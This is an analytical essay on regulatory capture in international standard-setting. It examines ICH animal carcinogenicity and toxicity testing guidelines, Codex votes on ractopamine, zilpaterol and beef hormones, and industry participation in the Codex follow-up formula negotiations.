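In ICH, the drug industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study because they considered mouse tumours a poor guide to human risk. The FDA refused because it thought drugs that caused tumours in more than one species posed the greatest threat to people, and a study in rats alone cannot identify them. Under the 1997 compromise, companies still had to run the two-year rat study, but they could replace the mouse study with a six-month test in genetically modified mice.

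*Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) draws on 53 interviews with regulators, company scientists and other experts. Abraham and Ballinger point out that North America, western Europe and Japan had all required the same two studies since the late 1970s. The usual reason for an ICH guideline, to spare companies from repeating a study for each regulator, therefore did not apply. ICH instead changed the amount of testing.

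The modified mice either carry an added gene linked to human cancer or lack a gene that suppresses tumours. This puts them part of the way towards cancer, so a carcinogenic drug should give them tumours within months. The idea was reasonable, but ICH adopted the test before anyone had established how well it detects carcinogens.

That work came afterwards, in a $35 million programme that about thirty companies funded through the International Life Sciences Institute, itself industry-funded. All nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The organisers did not consult the WHO's cancer research agency, which has long experience of classifying carcinogens. One industry leader of the programme told Abraham and Ballinger that he considered the agency political and disagreed with some of its classifications.

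The programme tested 21 substances, six of them known human carcinogens. In 32 tests on those six, the mouse results were right 17 times (53%), wrong nine times and unclear six times. The results were much better for the harmless substances, correctly clearing 82% of those that cause tumours in ordinary rodents but not in people, and all of those that cause tumours in neither. Six carcinogens are too few to measure how often a test misses them. Even if the test had caught all six, it could still miss up to 39% of carcinogens, at 95% confidence. According to Abraham and Ballinger, the choice of substances reflected the industry's main worry, false alarms. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have chosen different substances but went along with the list.

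The 53% figure makes the 1997 guideline look worse than it was, because it covers only the mouse tests. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that tests on the modified mice missed more known or probable human carcinogens than the old pair of two-year studies, but that adding a two-year rat study improved the results. The guideline required a rat study. The British government's expert committee on carcinogenicity still concluded that none of the new tests was fit to replace the two-year mouse study, but the FDA and the EMA accepted them anyway. According to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*, a two-year rat study plus a six-month mouse test became the most common way to meet the FDA's requirement over the following two decades.

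Regulators became uneasy once results came in. By the mid-2000s the FDA had seen 17 drugs tested in the most popular type of modified mouse, and 16 had tested negative. Most of those 16 had caused tumours in rats and had also tested positive for DNA damage in the laboratory. The two agencies, which had accepted the mouse test years earlier, responded by recommending 25 animals of each sex per dose instead of 15. If a drug gave tumours to one mouse in 20, this increase would cut the chance of seeing no tumours in a group from 46% to 28%.

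Abraham and Ballinger take the run of negative results as a sign of missed carcinogens. But if rats often develop tumours from drugs that are safe for people, some of the negatives were correct. Nobody knows which of the 16 drugs would cause cancer in humans, so the results can't show whether the tests missed any carcinogens.

### Predicting the result of a rat study

The next revision concerned the two-year rat study itself. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024), written by industry's representatives in the working group, traces the idea to work by company scientists in 2010. Those scientists then pooled data on 182 drugs from 13 companies and looked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in six-month rat studies, hormonal disturbance, and DNA damage. When all three were absent, the two-year study found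 no tumours 82% of the time. The scientists judged the tumours in the other 18% to be of doubtful relevance to people.

A rule is easy to fit to results that are already known, so ICH ran a forward-looking test, which Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues describe on behalf of the regulators in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024). Between 2013 and 2017, companies submitted 49 written predictions while their two-year rat studies were still being planned or run, without using interim results. Regulators from Europe, the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, made their own predictions without knowing the company or the compound. Industry members of the working group took no part in the regulators' discussions.

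The organisers excluded one case because the company had included interim data, and three others never produced a final report. The regulators judged the remaining 45 as follows.

| Regulators' prediction | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer likely in humans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours likely in rats, but not in humans | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in either | 1 | 9 | 2 |

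Companies argued in 31 of the 45 cases that the risk to humans was low and the rat study would add nothing. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those 31, and all the participating regulators agreed in 12. The estimate that companies could skip about 27% of two-year rat studies is based on those 12 cases. The regulators were also more cautious than the companies about the finished studies. They classed eight results as unclear, and the companies had reported seven of those as negative.

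The prediction was wrong in one of the 12 cases. Everyone had predicted that Case 122, a drug for heart muscle disease and irregular heartbeat, would cause no tumours. In the two-year study, rats developed cancer of the uterus at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had already shown enlarged uteruses at the same doses, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a warning. They now treat a rise in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible sign of cancer risk. Nobody knows whether the drug would have the same effect in women. The 27% estimate still counts the two-year study as one the company could have skipped.

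One such surprise in 12 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 38%. The sample was also not random, because companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH had stressed that it particularly wanted cases where the rat study looked unnecessary. A different set of drugs might give a figure far from 27%.

Since August 2022, a company has been able to make a weight-of-evidence case instead of running the two-year rat study. The case must cover how the drug works, what else in the body it acts on, tissue changes in six-month rat studies, hormonal effects, DNA damage and effects on the immune system. If regulators accept it and the company also uses the six-month mouse test, a drug for long-term use can reach patients without a lifespan study in any animal. The industry chair of the mouse programme had proposed making all two-year rodent studies optional years earlier,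 and Abraham and Ballinger warned in 2012 that many in industry saw the 1997 compromise as a step towards that. Testing has since moved in that direction, although the rat study remains the default when the risk is uncertain.

### Nine months for dogs and monkeys

Guideline S4 dealt with a difference between regions in how long animal tests should last. Before a drug for long-term use goes on sale, companies give it daily to a rodent species and a non-rodent species, usually dogs or monkeys, and look for damage to any organ. Regulators agreed early on that six months was enough for rodents. For other animals, European law accepted six months while the American practice was to test for longer, so companies ran both six-month and 12-month studies that partly duplicated each other.

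Regulators in the three regions reviewed their files and chose 16 cases to compare what studies had revealed at six and 12 months. In some cases the second six months added nothing. In several others, harm that was not visible at six months had appeared by 12. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have caught it, but disagreed on whether these findings mattered for patients. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) settled on nine months.

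The 16 cases are better evidence that six months is too short than that nine months is long enough. They show that harm can appear after six months, but the comparison was between six and 12 months, so regulators had to judge what a nine-month study would have found. The compromise also weakened testing only relative to the American requirement. A company that had been running six-month studies for Europe now needed a longer one if it wanted a single study for all three regions.

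The FDA kept part of its old practice. In a note published with the American text, *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999), the agency advised that 12 months might still be better for drugs that act on a new target in the body, where no similar product is yet on sale, and for long-term drugs that companies had tested in people only briefly, such as some AIDS treatments. For drugs that patients take now and then, such as migraine pills, it suggested that six months might be enough. The exceptions kept the longer study for the drugs regulators knew least about, but made the rule less uniform.

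### What the toxicologists reply

Abraham and Reed are right that ICH moved towards fewer and shorter tests. Their critics mostly dispute that patients lost anything as a result. Monro and MacDonald argued that two-year rodent studies are unreliable predictors of human cancer risk. If so, a company that drops one gives up little useful information. Vahle and colleagues add that the studies can produce ambiguous results, or tumours that later prove irrelevant to people. They expect better evidence from research into how a drug might cause cancer.

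This is a good argument against the old tests, but it doesn't show that the new ones are adequate. When ICH replaced a test of doubtful value in 1997, nobody knew how well the new one worked. The prospective study was a much better basis for the 2022 revision, but it measured how well experts can predict the results of a rat study, and the toxicologists themselves argue that rat studies are a poor guide to human cancer. Even perfect predictions would have shown only that the rat study was redundant, not how well either method protects patients.

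Animal welfare is a reason to change the tests regardless of how well they predict. A standard two-year rat study uses 500 to 700 animals. Laan's (2023) *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* cites animal use and cost as reasons for ICH to ask whether it could cut the studies without compromising human safety. Companies also had a financial interest in the change. By the estimates in Abraham and Ballinger's interviews, the six-month mouse test saved about $750,000 per drug, and an extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars for a very successful product. A regulator could have supported the guideline solely to spare animals, even if companies supported it solely for profit.

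The S4 review did not settle whether longer studies add much that matters to patients, so much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Abraham and his co-authors want evidence that a new test protects patients at least as well before regulators relax the old one. The toxicologists think regulators should also have to justify keeping a slow, expensive test that kills hundreds of animals. Requiring evidence for the new test first seems better when the replacement is untested, as in 1997, since waiting a few years for a proper validation would have had only modest drawbacks.

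### Which parts amount to capture

The S4 guideline falls far short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence of both intent and effect. Companies gained from the shorter study, but regulators did the comparison themselves, and their published account contains no sign that companies pushed them to choose nine months.

Industry's effect on the 1997 compromise is harder to judge. Its representatives openly asked to drop the mouse study, but European regulators wanted the same thing, and the FDA blocked the full proposal. In a separate article, Abraham and Ballinger attribute the new tests on modified mice partly to scientists in powerful US government institutions who wanted toxicology to make more use of molecular biology. The evidence shows that companies had influence, but it does not separate their influence from that of officials who agreed with them.

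The validation programme comes closest to meeting the test. Regulators had a specific public duty to find out whether tests on the new mice could detect human carcinogens, and they left the work to companies with a stake in the result. Company scientists told Abraham and Ballinger that they wanted to be sure the tests would not give too many positive results, and the companies controlled a programme that used more than twice as many harmless substances as carcinogens. Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a test that wrongly flags safe drugs is also a bad test. But that does not explain why the programme included so few carcinogens, or why regulators who would have chosen differently accepted the list.

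That is reasonable evidence of capture over one important step. It was probably weak capture, because the two-year rat study stayed in place and regulators later enlarged the mouse tests. Abraham and Ballinger's interviewees are anonymous, and 40 of the 93 people they approached declined or did not reply, so minutes or letters from the programme could still strengthen or weaken the case for capture.

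The 2022 revision looks much more like participation. Company scientists proposed the change and supplied the evidence, but regulators judged the cases without them. If only unanimous agreement counts as acceptance, regulators rejected more than half of the companies' requests to skip a study.

### Groups without a seat

The legal scholar Berman uses a broader concept of capture in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*. In what Berman calls information capture, regulators depend on companies for expertise, which tilts the standard towards the companies' interests. In representational capture, regulators hear mainly from one side. Neither requires bad intent, and Berman stresses that both are usually legal.

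ICH is one of Berman's main examples, and in Berman's account its guidelines harmed two groups. The first is makers of generics, which are copies of drugs already on sale. Companies that developed new, patented drugs helped to write the guidelines, but regulators also applied them to generics. Berman writes that experts agree this is unnecessary, and that it burdens a poorer industry that was not represented when ICH wrote the rules. The second group is patients in poor countries. Non-profit developers of drugs for neglected tropical diseases have to follow guidelines written for commercial products in rich countries, and Berman argues that this has reduced the number of such drugs in development.

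Abraham and Reed thought ICH's standards too low, while Berman objects that they are too high for some of the people who must meet them. Both complaints can be right, because a large company benefits from a cheaper cancer study and may also benefit from paperwork that a smaller rival cannot afford. But Berman calls the harm to neglected diseases indirect and perhaps unintentional, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is not capture. It is better described as a failure to consult people the rules would affect, a serious fault that regulators could correct without proving anything about a company's motives.

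The medical charity MSF made a related complaint about who sets the agenda, arguing that industrialised countries had promoted harmonization while no effective international rules held drug companies accountable. Independent scientists had little part in steering the mouse programme, as the exclusion of the WHO's cancer agency shows. Formal consultation did not always bring in outside views either. The FDA published the draft of S4 in November 1997 and gave the public two months to respond, but it received no comments. Perhaps nobody objected, but few patients were likely to have seen a notice about dosing periods in dogs.

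### Influence after the 2015 reform

The 2015 reform left votes on guidelines to regulators, but companies had shaped the cancer tests by proposing changes, paying for the validation and choosing the substances, none of which requires a vote.

The S1 revision ran from 2012 to 2022, so it shows how much the reform changed. Company scientists still sat in the working group, and companies supplied all 45 cases. The industry members had the trade associations' toxicologists review their advice on using the new option before they published it. Berman, writing two years after the reform, found that generic manufacturers had gained rights to participate but remained far from equal to the patent industry.

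The regulators' handling of the data did improve on the mouse programme, but not because of the reform. ICH designed the prospective study in 2013 and kept industry members out of the case discussions because the files contained other companies' secrets. Publication was probably the most useful safeguard. Bourcier and colleagues describe nearly all the cases individually, including the missed uterine cancer, so outsiders can check and dispute the 27% estimate.

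Every agency also holds decades of completed animal studies from past applications, and FDA files helped enlarge the original set of 182 drugs to about 255. Companies designed and paid for the studies in these archives, but an agency that analyses them can choose for itself which cases to include.

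## Codex votes on growth-promoting drugs in meat

ICH guidelines mostly describe how to run a study and leave each regulator to judge the result. Codex also publishes test methods, but many of its standards are thresholds, such as the highest amount of a pesticide or animal drug that a food may contain. Its members adopt most of these thresholds without a vote. At their July 2012 session, they accepted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides, then voted 69 to 67 on a drug that makes pigs leaner.

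### How Codex makes a standard

The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, set up Codex in the early 1960s. More than 180 governments and the European Union belong to it. *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* (Lin 2013) describes the eight steps for making a standard. A government or a Codex committee proposes one (step 1). Experts assess the risk and help prepare a text (step 2), governments and observers comment (step 3), and a specialist committee revises it (step 4). The full commission then adopts it as a draft standard (step 5). After another round of comments and revision (steps 6 and 7), the commission decides whether to adopt it as a final standard (step 8). It can hold a text at step 8 indefinitely.

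The experts who assess animal drugs belong to the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which is separate from Codex. WHO recruits the committee's toxicologists, and FAO recruits its specialists in residues, the traces of a drug left in meat. They work mostly from unpublished studies supplied by manufacturers. JECFA estimates how much of a drug people can safely eat and recommends residue limits. Government delegations to Codex, which may include company staff, decide whether to adopt those limits.

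Codex rules require every effort to reach consensus before a vote, but a simple majority is enough to adopt a standard. The rules don't define consensus. The chair decides whether members have tried hard enough to reach it, and the members can overrule the chair.

### From six volunteers to a limit in meat

Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a drug that acts on the same receptors as adrenaline. Farmers feed it to pigs and cattle in the last weeks before slaughter so that the animals put on more muscle and less fat. A large enough dose makes a person's heart beat faster.

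JECFA based its safe level on a study of six healthy men. Elanco, which makes the drug, paid for the study. The men took a placebo and then single doses rising from 5 to 40 milligrams, two days apart. According to JECFA's toxicology review, published by IPCS INCHEM, 5 milligrams had no apparent effect on the heart, while 15 milligrams raised the heart rate by about 20 beats a minute. The men weighed about 75 kilograms on average, so the no-effect dose was 67 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight.

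JECFA divided the dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram by 10 because people vary, and by a further 5 to protect sensitive people and because the study was so small. It rounded the result, 1.34, to an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

JECFA bases its limits on the residues in animals that received the drug as directed, rather than simply dividing those 60 micrograms among cuts of meat. It normally sets the limit at a high value to allow for variation between animals, then checks whether a person who ate a generous portion of such meat every day would stay within the safe intake. The table shows this calculation for the ractopamine limits, using JECFA's standard diet.

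| Tissue | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Daily portion | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 4.5 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 0.5 |

The total of 12 micrograms counts only ractopamine itself. Liver and kidney also contain products the animal's body makes from the drug. When JECFA included those, the total came to about 50 micrograms, or 84% of the safe intake. Using typical residues instead of the maximum allowed, JECFA estimated that people would consume about 9 micrograms a day.

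The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed this work in 2009 at the European Commission's request. EFSA concluded that the study of six men could not support any acceptable daily intake, and the veterinary committee of the EU's medicines agency agreed. European scientists regarded the study as preliminary, meant to choose doses for a larger trial, but JECFA's review described the study's purpose as finding a dose with no detectable effect.

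The small sample is a weakness. If one person in ten were unusually sensitive, a group of six volunteers would include no such person 53% of the time. For one measure of heart function, the statistical estimate of the no-effect dose ranged from 35 to 156 micrograms per kilogram. Dividing the lower figure by the same factor of 50 would allow a 60-kilogram adult 42 micrograms a day. That is less than the 50 micrograms that meat at the limits could supply, but more than four times the estimated typical intake. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the size of the safety margin than on the safety of ordinary meals.

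### The SPS Agreement and the hormone vote

Before 1995, a government that disliked a Codex standard could decline to follow it. Lin argues that members therefore had little reason to block standards. The SPS Agreement gave them a reason when it took effect in January 1995, at the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health, and it names Codex as the source of international food safety standards.

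The agreement does not force governments to adopt those standards, but a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government may set a stricter rule to protect its consumers. If an exporting country challenges that rule, it can cite the Codex standard in its case, and the government must justify the rule with scientific evidence and a risk assessment. If the government loses and keeps the rule, the WTO can authorise the exporting country to retaliate with tariffs.

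Growth hormones in beef were the first big test for Codex. American farmers gave cattle hormones such as oestradiol and testosterone to make them grow faster on less feed. From 1988, the European Community banned both the practice and imports of meat from treated cattle, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament.

In July 1995, Codex members considered draft limits for five hormones. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, some members wanted to adopt the limits at once, while others wanted to wait for a conference that the European Community was organising on the subject. A European motion to postpone failed by 28 votes to 31, with China voting with the United States. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The Community's observer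 called the secrecy regrettable and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. Several of its member states dissociated themselves from the warning.

The members also argued about what should count in such decisions. They adopted four principles, which based Codex standards on sound science and allowed other factors to count if they were relevant to consumers' health or fair trade. Under the fourth, governments that agreed on the level of health protection but differed on other matters could decline to accept a standard without stopping the rest from adopting it. The European countries wanted to remove that principle and to count anything that mattered to consumers, not just what affected their health, but they failed to get either change.

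### What the WTO ruled on hormones

The United States and Canada took the European ban to the WTO in 1996. In March of that year, EU farm ministers re-enacted the ban and tightened the rules on beta-agonists. Hansard (1996) records that Britain argued against this with WTO talks about to begin, but all the other member states supported it.

The SPS Agreement says that governments must "base" their measures on international standards. In 1997 a WTO panel read this to mean that a measure had to provide the same level of protection as the standard, so the European ban was in breach for any drug that had a Codex standard. The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that reading in January 1998. It held that a government could base a rule on a standard by using parts of it. It also held that choosing stricter protection was a right rather than an exception, so the complaining country had to make the initial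 case that the rule was unjustified.

The EU still lost, because a stricter rule has to rest on a risk assessment that reasonably supports it. The EU's studies showed that hormones could cause cancer in general, but they did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated according to good practice. The judges were fairly generous about evidence. A government could rely on a respected minority of scientists, and it could consider the risk of farmers misusing a drug if it had assessed that risk, but the EU had not assessed it.

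The EU kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100% duties on products including Roquefort cheese. The EU commissioned more research, adopted a revised ban in 2003, and argued that the duties should end. In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a panel's findings against the revised ban but couldn't decide whether the ban was lawful. One of the panel's mistakes was appointing two scientific advisers who had taken part in JECFA's hormone assessments, which the EU was disputing.

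The rulings had not settled the dispute, but the EU and the United States reached a deal in 2009 that did. The EU agreed to admit a quota of high-quality beef duty-free, provided that the cattle had received no hormones, and the United States began lifting its duties. The quota later rose to 45,000 tonnes. Other countries could use it too, and suppliers such as Australia and Uruguay took a growing share, so a 2019 agreement reserved part of it for American beef, rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years. American ranchers gained a market, but they had to follow the European rule to sell there.

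### Ractopamine reaches a vote

The limits for ractopamine came up for final adoption in 2008, and the same arguments recurred each year. JECFA assessed the drug in 2004, confirmed its conclusions in 2006, and considered new Chinese data in 2010. The United States and its allies argued that this settled the scientific question. The University of Reading (2011) reproduces the official account of the 2011 debate. American delegates pointed out that the standard would not require any government to let its farmers use ractopamine, and would only allow governments to import treated meat with confidence. The American side also warned that ignoring JECFA would undermine Codex standards just when the SPS Agreement had made them more important.

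The EU replied that it respected JECFA but could not ignore its own food safety authority, EFSA. The EU and other opponents said that many countries did not allow drugs used only to promote growth, and that Codex should consider consumers' concerns as well as science. JECFA's secretariat answered that EFSA had reviewed the published assessment but not the original data.

China objected more specifically that its people eat far more pig offal than JECFA assumed in its standard diet, and that ractopamine lingers in the lungs, for which Codex had proposed no limit. Government laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing fed the drug to different breeds of pig and measured how quickly it left each organ.

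JECFA (2010) judged the Chinese data good enough to use. On the standard diet, even the study with the highest residues gave an intake of about 31 micrograms a day, half the safe amount. Replacing the liver and kidney in that diet with 200 grams of kidney raised it to about 61 micrograms, just over the safe amount. In the Beijing study, lung contained a median of 313 micrograms per kilogram 12 hours after the last medicated feed, so 300 grams, roughly what the heaviest eaters consumed, would supply about 94 micrograms.

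JECFA's secretariat told the 2011 meeting that lung residues did not indicate a health concern, because people ate lung instead of other meat. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's model, which had already replaced liver and kidney with lung and still produced intakes above the safe level in two of the three studies. China had found a gap in the assessment, but not evidence that the meat would harm anyone. For a 60-kilogram adult, an intake of 94 micrograms is about 1.6 micrograms per kilogram, roughly a fortieth of the dose that had no effect on the six volunteers.

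China and the EU added that together they produced about 70% of the world's pork and ate more than 70% of it, so a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. The United States called for a vote. Some governments that accepted the limits themselves opposed voting, because they thought members had not yet tried every way to reach consensus. Members decided by 68 votes to 59 not to vote on the limits that year.

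In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on the limits. The EU requested a secret ballot, as the United States had done in 1995. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members approved the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41 and agreed to proceed by 68 to 64. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

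### What importers did next

The EU did not change its law. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) said that safety concerns remained and that a standard meant for universal use needed universal acceptance. It listed China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the governments that would also keep refusing to approve the drug.

Early in 2013 Russia stopped importing American beef and pork because it wanted proof that the animals had received no ractopamine, and China began requiring outside verification for American pork. Large American meat companies responded by raising some of their pigs without the drug. In 2019 Tyson and JBS announced that they would stop using it in their American pork supply, when Chinese demand was rising after a swine disease had killed many of the country's pigs. The exporters adapted to the importers' rule in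 those markets even though Codex had adopted the limit the exporters preferred.

Taiwan, by contrast, announced draft rules in August 2012 to let in beef containing small amounts of ractopamine (Alemanno and Capodieci, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, 2012). The limit it then adopted for beef matched the Codex figure for muscle, but it kept its ban on treated pork until 2021. The Codex standard was not the only reason for the change, since the United States had been pressing Taiwan before the vote, but it gave the government an international limit to cite.

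Alemanno and Capodieci expected the Codex vote on ractopamine to help the United States challenge import bans and to start another endless transatlantic dispute. No government brought a WTO case over ractopamine in the next decade. The United States instead negotiated directly with China, which promised in the two countries' January 2020 trade agreement to adopt limits for three hormones in imported beef, using Codex limits where they existed, and to work with American experts to assess the risk of ractopamine. US trade officials later listed the ractopamine assessment among the promises China had not kept.

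### The zilpaterol decision

Zilpaterol is another beta-agonist, used in cattle. Opponents tried to stop the process much earlier this time. When a Codex committee considered asking JECFA to assess the drug, the EU and others objected that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus on the result. According to USDA, the commission sent zilpaterol to JECFA in 2012 after FAO's lawyer advised that Codex needed predictable procedures.

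The resulting limits reached the full commission ten years later. In November 2022 members voted to adopt them at step 5 but refused to make an exception to the rules that would have let the limits go straight to step 8, according to the University of Reading (2022). In November 2023 members voted to proceed and then to adopt the limits. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) gives the result as 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions.

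Supporters of the zilpaterol limits won 64% of the votes cast, compared with 51% for ractopamine. Some governments had probably changed sides. Zimbabwe, which the European Commission had counted as an ally in 2012, spoke in favour of the zilpaterol limits at the 2022 session, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines; other standards debated* (2023). The EU and China did not change sides, and Leprêtre (2024) describes the EU's opposition as firm and definitive.

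The United States supported a drug that American farmers were hardly using. The manufacturer, Merck, had suspended American sales in 2013 after a meat company refused treated cattle because some had arrived unable to walk. The United States probably cared more about setting a precedent that Codex should follow JECFA than about immediate beef sales.

### Two explanations of the deadlock

If governments disagreed about whether the meat was safe, better evidence should have brought them closer. But they may have disagreed about whether to judge it on safety alone, which no study could have settled.

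The second explanation fits the EU better. The EU had banned growth-promoting beta-agonists 13 years before EFSA criticised the ractopamine study. A US government paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012) quotes an EU statement in Codex that opposed drugs "intended solely for growth promotion" before raising doubts about safety. The EU's attempt to keep zilpaterol away from JECFA is stronger evidence, because nobody yet knew what JECFA would find. That account comes from American officials, who were not neutral, but the commission did have to rule on the question.

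A growth hormone for dairy cows, rBST, followed the same pattern. In 1995 members voted 33 to 31 to postpone a decision on it. JECFA later completed a third assessment, but DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) describes a long debate after which members still left the standard at step 8. In 2012 opponents had cited animal health, animal welfare and the possible spread of antibiotic resistance. JECFA's assessment of what is safe to drink could not resolve most of these objections.

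The EU's position is defensible. A drug that makes pigs leaner does nothing for a sick animal, so a government might accept less risk from it than from a medicine. But the SPS Agreement gives governments little room for such a judgement unless a risk assessment supports it, which encouraged the EU to present an objection of principle as a dispute about data. EFSA's criticisms were sound enough to be worth answering, but answering them would probably not have won the EU's vote.

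Disagreement about the science explains more of China's position. China ran experiments, submitted the results, and said it could consider the limits once experts had completed the assessment of lung and other offal. It had sided with the United States on hormones in 1995, so it did not oppose growth promoters in general. However, China later failed to complete the promised ractopamine assessment, which weakens this explanation.

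Lin observes that governments' positions also matched the interests of their meat industries. The EU and China banned their own farmers from using ractopamine and would have exposed them to cheaper competition by admitting treated meat, while the United States, Brazil and Canada wanted to sell more of it. But the US limit for pork muscle was five times the Codex one, so the United States was campaigning for a standard much stricter than its own, not simply defending its domestic rules.

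### Whether legal force made agreement harder

Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that the link to the WTO turned Codex from a group of food safety officials who sought consensus into a body that increasingly votes under the influence of trade disputes. Governments did begin to consider legal consequences. According to the Commission's report of a session in the late 1990s, the United States, Chile, India and others protested when Codex adopted guidelines on food inspection by 46 votes to 16 before members had studied their effect under WTO law.

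But the legal link cannot be the only cause. Codex members voted down hormone limits in 1991, before the SPS Agreement existed, although governments were already negotiating it. And most standards still pass by consensus under the same legal rules. Legal force probably did the most damage when some members already banned a drug that others were using to produce meat for sale.

Both sides may also have overestimated the value of a narrow win. WTO tribunals disregard how close a Codex vote was, so the 2012 limits carry the same legal weight as any others. However, the EU lost the hormone case because it lacked an adequate risk assessment, which a government needs for a contested food safety rule whether or not Codex has set a standard. A WTO official told Codex members this in the 1990s.

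Trade gains came slowly. The hormone quota gave American ranchers some access to Europe 14 years after the Codex vote and a decade after retaliation began. That access came from a WTO ruling and a bargain, and the Codex limits were only part of the evidence. The 2012 standard made it easier for a willing importer like Taiwan to open its market, but did little to persuade unwilling ones. These are modest gains for two decades of divided votes on these drugs, though they don't include any trade that the uncontested standards made easier.

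The zilpaterol vote is a rough check on Burkard's argument. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can delay a ruling indefinitely unless it has agreed to another form of appeal. If fear of WTO cases had been the main obstacle, opposition should have softened then, but the EU and China still opposed zilpaterol in 2023. The check is weak because both had joined an alternative appeal system with Brazil and other meat exporters, so they still had some reason to worry about a WTO case.

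## Food companies in the infant formula negotiations

Elanco paid for the study behind the ractopamine limits, but governments did most of the public arguing. In the Codex committee on nutrition, food companies and their trade associations join the debate themselves. Between 2010 and 2023, governments revised the Codex standard for follow-up formula, a drink usually based on cow's milk and sold for toddlers and babies over six months old. Researchers have counted who attended the committee's meetings and recorded what they argued, so the revision shows fairly directly how much company participation matters.

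### How companies take part

Governments choose their own delegates to Codex, and many bring company staff as advisers. *Codex committee makes progress on follow up formula standard*, from the American dairy association IDFA, reports that one of the association's vice presidents served in the US delegation when the committee met in Berlin in 2017. Each delegation has one vote. An industry adviser may cast it when standing in for the country's representative, according to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021).

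Companies also attend through trade associations with observer status. Observers can't vote, but they can send written comments and speak if the chair allows it. The main such association for baby food is International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), a federation of 22 associations. Nestlé belonged to all 22 in 2020.

A third way companies can influence the negotiations is by supplying evidence. Codex can ask experts convened by FAO and WHO for advice on nutrition, but governments may also submit data, which often come from industry. In the debate on sugar, six countries and an industry observer cited an expert group that had worked with formula companies.

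Finally, companies lobby governments at home, where outsiders see the least of their lobbying. *Breastfeeding, first-food systems and corporate power*, a case study of Brazil, quotes an anonymous interviewee who saw a representative of the formula maker Mead Johnson enter the health regulator's offices without showing identification. Yet Brazil argued at Codex for limits on sweetness and references to WHO guidance, so easy access did not guarantee the result companies wanted. The United States consults more openly. USDA's *Codex News* (2023) invited the public to comment on draft American positions a month before the committee met.

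### Who attends

*Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993) published the first large count of industry representatives at Codex meetings. They made up 660 (26%) of the 2,578 participants from 1989 to 1991, and 47% of those in the nutrition committee. The count came from campaigners. Lang directed the British group Parents for Safe Food and, according to Multinational Monitor (1993), warned that giving Codex a role in trade rules would hand corporate interests much of the control over food safety.

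Boatwright and colleagues counted participants in the nutrition committee's five annual meetings from 2015 to 2019. They classed anyone from a food company, a manufacturers' association or an industry-sponsored consumer organisation as an industry representative. By that definition, 28.5% of national delegates came from industry, 21.9% from health ministries, 37.2% from other ministries, such as agriculture and trade, and 1.1% from civil society groups. Among observers, 70.8% came from industry.

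Industry made up about 43% of everyone present, counting delegates and observers together. From 2009 to 2019, on slightly different definitions, private interests made up about 42%. IBFAN's *EU and Switzerland try to tackle sweetness* (2024), from an international network that campaigns against the promotion of formula, reports 40% for the October 2024 session. Because the definitions vary, these figures can't show a trend, but they give no sign that industry's share has grown since 1989.

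Boatwright and colleagues report that industry supplied at least half the members of 74 delegations, apparently out of about 340 sent over the five years. In at least four of the 74, the only delegate came from industry.

Attendance lists can also understate industry ties, because they usually give one affiliation per person. One Brazilian participant represented the University of São Paulo in 2010, then the International Life Sciences Institute, the industry-funded body behind the mouse cancer programme, and then the university again from 2015 to 2019. Boatwright and colleagues put academics in a category called "other", along with lawyers and people who did not disclose an affiliation.

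### The argument over labels

WHO recommends breastfeeding for up to two years and beyond, and considers follow-up formula unnecessary. Under its International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes, adopted in 1981, governments should stop companies from promoting products that replace breast milk. Where a country bans infant formula advertising, a company can still advertise a toddler drink with the same brand name and similar packaging. WHO calls this cross-promotion and issued guidance against it in 2016.

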